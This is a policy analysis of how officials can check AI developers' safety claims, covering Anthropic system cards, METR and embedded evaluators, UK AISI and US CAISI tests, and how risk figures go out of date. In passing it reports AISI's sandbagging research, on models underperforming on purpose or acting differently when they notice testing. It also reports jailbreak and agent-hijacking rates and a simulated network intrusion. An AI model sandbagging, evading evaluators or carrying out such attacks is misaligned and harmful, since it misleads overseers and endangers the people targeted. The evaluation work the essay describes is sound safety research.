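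Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits could provide the outside check that SB 53 lacks, if the auditors can see the evidence that companies don't publish.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

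An official reading Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, can learn that Anthropic treats the model as having reached one of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the other.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

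Anthropic bases its conclusion partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it had released three weeks earlier, and says Opus 5.5 differed from it "only modestly". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 expresses three different degrees of confidence that the model passes the lower threshold. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed to be on the safe side. After the test results, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A health ministry official who reads only the summary will think the company is surer of the danger than it is.

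Anthropic publishes a fair amount of evidence on CB-1. On two long tasks about obtaining a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a multiple-choice test of practical virology, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for experts. But people who tried to use the model for weapons planning found that it made overoptimistic plans and serious mistakes, such as figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes than users who didn't, which matters because CB-1 is about novices.

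One of the tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening of orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic warns that the scoring method may pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would, and it plans to drop the test. If it does, officials considering DNA screening as a countermeasure will lose the most relevant result in the document, unless someone builds a better test.

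The case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends much more on opinion. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any model a 4, but with so few raters, choosing one or two different experts could have changed the result.

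However, some of the published evidence suggests that a model can stand in for a scarce expert. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the firm that ran the exercise that generalists with a model "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario". But this was only one exercise, about crops, and the specialists kept a small advantage.

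Mythos 5.1 did about as well as the best of 57 human participants at predicting and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic argues that the automated tests aren't conclusive because they don't capture weaknesses such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. It also admits that the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, in which these weaknesses were probably worse. This modestly lowers Anthropic's confidence in its conclusion. A company could easily have left this detail out of its report, and an official could easily miss it.

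Anthropic doesn't publish the weapons scenarios, the conversations or the experts' names. Outside organisations helped build and grade the tests. For example, Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. But in the card, Anthropic doesn't credit anyone outside the company with reviewing, before release, the conclusion it drew from all the tests.

A regulator with the Commission's powers could check much of this. It could ask for every expert's rating and have other experts grade the same conversations without knowing which model produced them. It could also repeat the exercises with the released version, or give the model more time on the RNA task, since Mythos 5.1 improved on all measures when it had a longer budget and could study earlier attempts. Neither the regulator nor Anthropic could check whether a terrorist group would succeed with the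 model's help.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and AI research

Anthropic also has to judge whether its models could speed up AI research so much that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. A model crosses the company's threshold if either it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

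It concludes that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures don't show the doubling. Most of the public evidence is about the first claim. The Mythos 5.1 card includes examples of the model falling short of a competent researcher and an overall capability score of about 162, give or take several points. Anthropic has stopped running many of its older automated tests because recent models beat the best human results on them.

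The evidence for the second claim is mostly secret. Anthropic removed many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its August risk report, saying they are sensitive. An official therefore can't tell whether progress has sped up by 10% or by 90%, either of which is less than a doubling. The company does disclose that it is less confident than it used to be, partly because it sees early signs of possible acceleration.

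METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this conclusion. It had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In its summary, METR (2026) says that it was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. It also says it did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

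Anthropic nevertheless writes that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion. This is true, but five tasks might have given much the same results whether research at Anthropic had sped up by 90% or 110%. If so, METR's findings hardly change the odds that the model is below the threshold, however carefully METR worked. A reviewer would need the hidden measures to tell whether it is. METR has seen some of them before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence that Anthropic shared about the February 2026 risk report, including results from monitoring for signs of acceleration.

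A regulator could ask Anthropic for the same measures and find out how it calculates them. This work would need statisticians more than AI researchers. In this respect, the claim about research speed is easier to check than the one about biological weapons, even though Anthropic publishes much less evidence for the claim about research speed.

### How complete and comparable the reports are

Anthropic's system cards are unusually long, and many developers disclose much less. A new edition of the transparency index that the Californian experts cited, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, which may be partly due to new questions and newly included companies. But changes in method don't explain the gap between companies, whose scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14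 for xAI and Midjourney. In another survey in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, found that only three of seven leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism.

These surveys record whether a company discloses something, which is easier to measure than the quality of the disclosure. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's.

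Even the companies that publish a lot are hard to compare, because they choose their own tests and thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's system card for that model contained relatively little information and might well have missed new dangers. He suggested that every developer run all the tests that any developer runs. This is one critic's opinion, but the suggestion is sensible because a regulator could then see that a model had done unusually well on a virology test without having to decide what score is dangerous.

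Outside testers' reports also vary. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

Companies also change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons. The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that would significantly help people trying to develop such weapons. It now refers to replacing scarce experts, which Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* is strictly harder to meet and so weakens the company's policy. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new wording, but an official who reads "not crossed" in two successive reports should check that both define the threshold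 the same way.

### Substitutes for a regulator's audit

Most regulators will not test models themselves for some time. Governments and companies have proposed several other ways to keep the reports accurate, each suited to catching a different kind of error.

| Substitute | Error it could catch | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties for false statements | A factual claim that the company knew to be false | Taxpayers pay for the investigation, and the company pays any fine |
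| Whistleblower protection | Bad results that employees know about and the report omits | Employees, who still risk their careers |
| External testers | A faulty test, or a capability that the company's own tests missed | Often the developer, though METR tested Opus 5.5 unpaid |
| Embedded evaluators | A conclusion that the company's internal evidence doesn't support | The developer, or nonprofits out of their own funds |
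| External auditor under the White House accord | A company that doesn't follow its own safety procedures | Not settled |

Penalties work best on plain statements of fact. If Anthropic's measures did show a doubling of research speed, its statement that they don't would be false, and someone could prove it from the company's records. So the possibility of a fine is some reason to believe such a statement even when the evidence is secret. It is a much weaker reason to believe that Opus 5.5 can't replace a rare weapons expert, because that is a judgement, and SB 53 doesn't punish statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The $1 million fine is also small, at only 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company just at the law's $500 million threshold. European fines can be much larger and also cover incomplete information, so a company can't avoid a fine by leaving out an awkward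 result.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company chose not to write down. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 53 protects covered employees who report dangers to regulators or within the company. That leaves out reports to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator that a test went badly.

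External testers can find mistakes that a company's own staff are too close to the work to notice, but their results depend on the test setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that such results show much beyond that setting. An external tester who has access only to the model also can't discover what the company left out of its report.

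Embedded evaluators work inside the company whose risks they assess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to let them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that by mid-October six METR employees had desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

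These terms are good, but they don't yet apply to the subject the health official cares about. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, can investigate only narrow questions, and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters adds that Anthropic will consider giving it more access after the review. For now, silence from SecureBio could mean either that it found nothing wrong or that it found a problem and couldn't publish it.

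Anthropic wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since late 2025. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Nonprofits that use their own funds avoid this conflict, but they may not have enough money to watch several large companies at once, and the company still decides whom to invite.

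OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Their first assessments cover whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work during training and internal use, so they won't help with the biological finding either. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised, since each evaluator sees only what its own assessment requires.

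The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. Executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An evaluator tests what a model does, whereas an auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would, and a company could satisfy the accord by choosing whichever it prefers. The accord is also voluntary, and CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would fund the auditors or evaluators, what they could see and to whom they would report.

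### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. They want to keep weapons research from terrorists and test questions out of training data. They also want to protect details of their training methods and computing power, which are valuable to competitors, some of whom may use the same evaluators. SB 53 partly accepts these reasons. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

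The risk of terrorists or competitors seeing the evidence is a reason to withhold it from the public, but not from regulators. The AI Office can read an unredacted report without either group seeing it. The report could still leak, and that risk grows with the number of governments that ask for copies, so a company could reasonably insist that officials read the most dangerous material on its premises.

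Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential to judging a risk. The speed of Anthropic's research is probably such a fact. A company can also hide a danger by calling it a trade secret, and outside readers can't tell when this has happened. SB 53 therefore requires companies to describe what they have removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the full text for five years. An investigator can later compare the full text with the published version.

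Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, since a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the state. The bank can't choose them, ask them to leave or edit their reports, and it has to answer their questions. Banks often cover the cost through compulsory fees to the regulator. This arrangement would also work for AI companies, because evaluators would no longer have to choose between taking a developer's money and going without funding.

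Public examiners could publish a short statement of which conclusions they had checked, what evidence they had seen, and where they disagreed with the company, without publishing the weapons scenarios or the measures of research speed. The health official would still be trusting someone else's reading of the tests, but that person would not work for the company that sells the model.

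## Test reports by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested companies' AI models since November 2023, although companies can refuse it access. This government institute also staffs much of the International AI Safety Report's Secretariat. A British health minister who doubts the biological finding can ask civil servants who have run such tests. Officials in other countries mostly have to rely on what AISI publishes.

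### Access by agreement

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI has no legislative basis, and by early 2026 Parliament had passed no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. AISI instead gets access to models by agreement with developers. Its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in *Our 2025 year in review*. Microsoft describes similar partnerships with AISI and its American counterpart in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

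Companies usually give AISI access through an API, so testers send requests to a model on the company's servers and get its answers. Sometimes they get this access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one. They often can't fine-tune the model, which makes it harder to find out what it could do after further training. They also have to take the company's word that the version they tested is the one it will sell.

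Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, since a friendly tester may find vulnerabilities before a criminal does. OpenAI said that its work with the American institute had turned up two new ones, according to CyberScoop. But an institute that needs an invitation may hesitate to embarrass the company that invites it. There is no sign that AISI has softened a result for this reason, and it openly reports that it has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested, though it doesn't say which companies built them.

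AISI could lose political support as well as access. Within 15 months of founding it, the government renamed it and narrowed its mandate from AI safety in general towards national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that nothing would replace the institute if it lost that support.

The UK government (2025) calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world, and Beaumont says it includes experts with direct experience of the frontiers of AI. Some of them probably got that experience at the companies whose models they now test, which makes them better testers but perhaps slightly less detached.

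### Two years of tests in one report

For its first two years AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledges in UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published a summary for everyone else, UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report combines AISI's own tests of more than 30 systems with a little outside data. These are some of its main results:

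| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% completed in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
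| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people with PhDs | 40% below the experts in 2022 | 60% above them in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for one system | Over 7 hours for another, released six months later |

In the biology row, the experts scored only 38% on the questions, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61% and still gets many of them wrong. For safeguards, AISI picked two systems to illustrate progress, and it found others that simple, widely available tricks could bypass.

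In a study that bears directly on the biological finding, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier AI models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who used only the internet. This result is much more useful to the health official than "could not rule out", because AISI doesn't sell models and it compared novices who used them with novices who didn't.

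A policymaker still can't tell from AISI's report how many more people would succeed with AI. The AI group's odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times the internet group's. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, that would mean about 20% of the AI group did; if 40% succeeded, it would mean about 76%. The report doesn't give either group's success rate or the number of participants. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could carry it out. AISI adds that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the most motivated novices may have used it more and been likelier to succeed anyway.

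The UK government promises "a clear, authoritative picture" of what AI systems can and can't do in its factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025). But the institute itself calls the results a snapshot, not a forecast, and warns that success in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. It also thinks it may underestimate what models can do, since it doesn't always give them the best tools or the most computing time.

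A model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases where a model reasoned about underperforming without being told to. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasoning.

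### What outsiders can check

AISI doesn't name the models or companies behind its results because, it says, it wants to show trends and not compare developers. That is a reasonable aim, but leaving out the names makes the report much less useful to a hospital choosing between two chatbots, when one may have the safeguards that took seven hours to break and the other may have those that took ten minutes. AISI also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it keeps its chemistry and biology question sets private. The report doesn't show how any model did against its developer's own danger thresholds, although AISI tests for this.

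Another government can check the parts of AISI's report that rest on public material. It can download AISI's testing software, read its technical papers, and rerun public tests such as SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. AISI used outside data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so anyone can redo that calculation. But to repeat the virus study, another government would have to design its own protocol task, recruit its own novices, and guess which models AISI had used.

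The British parliament is better placed, at least in principle. Its members have already questioned AISI's mandate and independence, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A committee that can't judge a virology test could still ask which results AISI had decided not to publish, whether a company had ever refused AISI access, and what happened after a test went badly. It could put the same questions to a specialist with security clearance who had seen the unpublished results. Members would then have to trust the specialist, but she would be independent of AISI.

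### The 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has named models in its later reports. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic had just announced. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Anthropic's claim both frightened people and advertised its product, so a test by another organisation was worth having.

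AISI's main test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts inside the network, like an intruder who has already broken in, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws and move from machine to machine. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps fall into nine milestones and that the model works with a standard set of hacking tools.

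Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI limits its conclusions because the test network had no defenders, lacked security tools that real companies often have, and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it access and told it to attack, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. But the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

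In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

### How much ten attempts can tell

With only ten attempts, the true success rates could be quite different from 30% and 60%. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. For 3 successes in 10, an exact 95% interval for p runs from about 7% to about 65%. At the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for the other results, including one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested together in July (CAISI, 2026).

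| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

The intervals overlap a lot. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes between them, and if those were divided at random between two sets of ten attempts, one of the sets would get six or more about 37% of the time. So the jump from 3 to 6 is poor evidence by itself that the newer version is better. AISI also has other evidence, because the newer version completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version had failed to complete it. The average number of steps is more informative than the number of successes, because it includes how far the failed attempts got.

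For some decisions the exact rate hardly matters. One success is enough to show that a model can do the task, and an attacker can usually try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, someone who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The health official, who is concerned with hospital computers as well as viruses, can recommend prompt security updates on this evidence. She shouldn't tell her minister that AI now breaks into hospitals 60% of the time, because the intervals account only for luck in the ten attempts, not for the possibility that the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one.

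### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

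According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the scores were 74% and 40%, as Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports. (CAISI has itself caught GPT-5 finding Cybench answers online in three instances, too few to explain a gap of that size.)

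When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

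Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator's letter about evaluating frontier AI, also cites it.

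In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He makes AI models himself, so he has a stake in the argument, but he correctly distinguishes a model that is easy to misuse from one that spies on its users. Lutnick blurs that distinction by using the word "dangerous". Hartford points out that CAISI's report contains no evidence of malicious code, back doors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models.

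The choice of what to measure also favoured the sponsor. CAISI tested models for Chinese government narratives, but its key findings include no equivalent test for American government narratives. The cost claim depends on one American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, but when one price is 35% below another, the higher price is about 54% above the lower.

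The 94% and 8% figures could still be right. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a government with enough computers can run the same models and try similar tricks. This makes the more political report easier to check than AISI's more careful ones, which mostly concern models that only their developers can run. An official in a country friendly with neither side could use the security results as a warning and ignore Lutnick's summary of them.

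CAISI's report partly answered the criticism in advance by stating that including a model implied no endorsement or claim of superiority and that its measurements had known limitations, as MeriTalk noted. But a disclaimer is easy to write, and CAISI's later evaluations are a better answer. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks it had committed to in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI judged it about eight months behind the frontier, but also found it cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. Lutnick would not have chosen the findings on price and hijacking, so they are some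 evidence that CAISI's testers report what they find.

### Joint tests between institutes

If national institutes repeated one another's tests, an official would have to worry much less about any one government's motives. The institutes have worked together since 2024 in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States took no part in the third, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published exercise since.

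These exercises were mostly attempts to learn how to test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Dividing the work by language is sensible, because a Kenyan institute can judge answers in Kiswahili better than a British one can, but a result in Kiswahili doesn't confirm a result in Korean. In the exercise on agents, participants tested how two models handled fraud and sensitive information in nine languages. Two other models judged the answers, and people checked the answers afterwards. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) states that test results and model capabilities "are not the primary focus". Neither exercise was meant to have one institute repeat another's finding about a dangerous capability.

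AISI and CAISI have also tested individual models together, including OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Their test of Kimi K3 used the same 32-step attack as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. They published one figure, 1 success in 10 attempts, under both names. If each institute had made its own ten attempts and published its own count, the test could have served as a replication. By Goldman's reasoning about endorsements, the joint figure counts as testimony from one witness rather than two. Both teams agreed on the method and the wording, and one may have caught the other's mistakes, but a reader can't tell whether they would have got the same answer separately.

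### Whose reliance the tests support

With AISI, the British government has to trust its own staff's competence, which it can do something about, rather than companies' honesty. The minister can see unpublished results, ask the people who ran the virus study how many novices took part, and have them test something else. She therefore has good reason to believe AISI when it reports that a model helped novices write feasible protocols.

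A policymaker has less reason to trust an AISI report that finds no dangerous abilities than one that finds some. The company decided which version AISI could test, when, and for how long, and the testers may not have drawn out everything the model could do. Most of these problems could cause AISI to miss a dangerous ability, but they don't cast doubt on one it found. Parliament could make reassuring results more reliable by giving AISI a legal right to test models, although that wouldn't help if a model successfully hid its abilities.

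Ministers may also be tempted to trust their own institute too much, because the government wants Britain to look like a leader in AI safety and has agreements with the companies to protect. Part of the institute's job is to tell ministers when its access is inadequate, and they should worry if it never does.

Other governments get much less from the same tests, because they can't question the testers or see what they left out, and their interests may differ from Britain's. Australian officials might reasonably rely on AISI's published findings about cyberattacks, since Britain has no obvious motive to mislead them and AISI describes the set-up well enough to judge its limits. Officials in Beijing will probably read CAISI's reports on DeepSeek differently from officials in Washington, but both could still learn something from the jailbreaking figures by repeating the test.

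Even so, AISI's findings are separate from the companies' own tests, and the virus study is the health official's first real second opinion on the biological finding. A small country that wants a third opinion could ask AISI to share, in confidence if necessary, enough of the study's design to repeat it with its own novices and a model that anyone can download. That would cost far less than founding an institute to test everything.

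## How risk summaries age when their evidence changes

A small country that repeated the British virus study would have to choose a model for its novices to use, and by the time it had results, companies would probably be selling a better one. Summary assessments have this problem on a much larger scale. Reviewers can make sure that writers describe a study fairly, but they can't repair a faulty test or keep good results from going out of date. The International AI Safety Report goes through several rounds of review, but later evidence has still overtaken or weakened some of its findings. The writers had warned readers that this could happen in only some of those cases.

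### The o3 note and the Key Updates

The o3 results came too late for the main text of the January 2025 edition, so Bengio added a note at the front. He reported that OpenAI's new model did better than many, though not all, human experts on some of the tests, and took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. Developers could apparently overcome earlier limitations by giving a model more computing power for each problem, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that this could become cheaper. Bengio also noted that OpenAI had published nothing about how o3 performed in real use, and that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

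But Bengio left the risk assessments unchanged. He listed several that o3 might affect, including those on cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since they were written. A health ministry official who turned to the chapter on biological attacks had to guess which sentences now understated the risk. The key finding on future progress didn't need correcting because its range, "slow to extremely rapid", was so broad.

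Nine months later the team began to publish shorter reports between editions, called Key Updates. In *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. For example, the best models now correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from more than 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. In November, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) dealt with safeguards and reported that skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time if they had ten tries.

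Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the updates would keep the report's high standards, which is hard to do quickly. Both updates list the advisory panel and the senior advisers, but the acknowledgements thank only five people for comments on the first and three for comments on the second. For the full 2026 edition, the team lists nearly 50 organisations and about 70 informal reviewers. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025), four Australian organisations also contributed to that update, though the update's acknowledgements don't name them. The department still counted two updates when it last revised the page in June 2026, so apparently none had followed the February 2026 edition by then.

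### Half an hour or three hours

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says in its opening pages that AI agents can "reliably" finish some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour. This figure is a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time, and at a 50% success rate the same edition gives a time horizon of just over two hours. The press release from the Office of the Chair mentioned tasks of "multiple hours" and gave no success rate. Both descriptions can be accurate, but an official who read only the opening pages and the press release would not know why they differed.

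In May 2026 METR, the nonprofit that later tested Claude Opus 5.5, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about six times the figure the edition had given three months earlier.

Bengio and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They wrote that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months and that, if this continued, AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. An official could have used that rate to raise the half-hour figure herself, but she would have raised it too little. The first Key Update hinted at this when it reported that the 50% time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which means it doubled every 4.4 months or less. AISI and Anthropic later published estimates of about four months.

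If a quantity doubles every d months, then t months after publication its true value is 2^(t/d) times the published figure. With d = 4 and t = 12, the exponent is 3, so a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 8.

| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of, if it doubles every 7 months | Too low by a factor of, if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
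| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 |

A figure's age has to be counted from when it was measured, not when it was published. The two-hour figure was already in the October update, so the measurements behind it were at least seven months old by May. If the half-hour figure was equally old, it should have grown to about an hour at the slower rate and about an hour and 40 minutes at the faster one. METR's result was nearly twice that.

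Part of the difference may come from changes in how METR measures. In January 2026 it introduced a new set of tasks. On these, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes, well above the roughly two hours the edition gives for the best systems. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The half hour and the three hours are therefore not strictly comparable, but neither change is nearly large enough to explain a factor of six. Mythos Preview may also have been better than the trend.

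The formula applies only to neatly specified software tasks. Bengio and colleagues point out that these lack the incomplete information and coordination problems of real work, and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Nobody has measured a doubling time for how much models help novices in a laboratory, so the health official can't update the biological finding by calculation.

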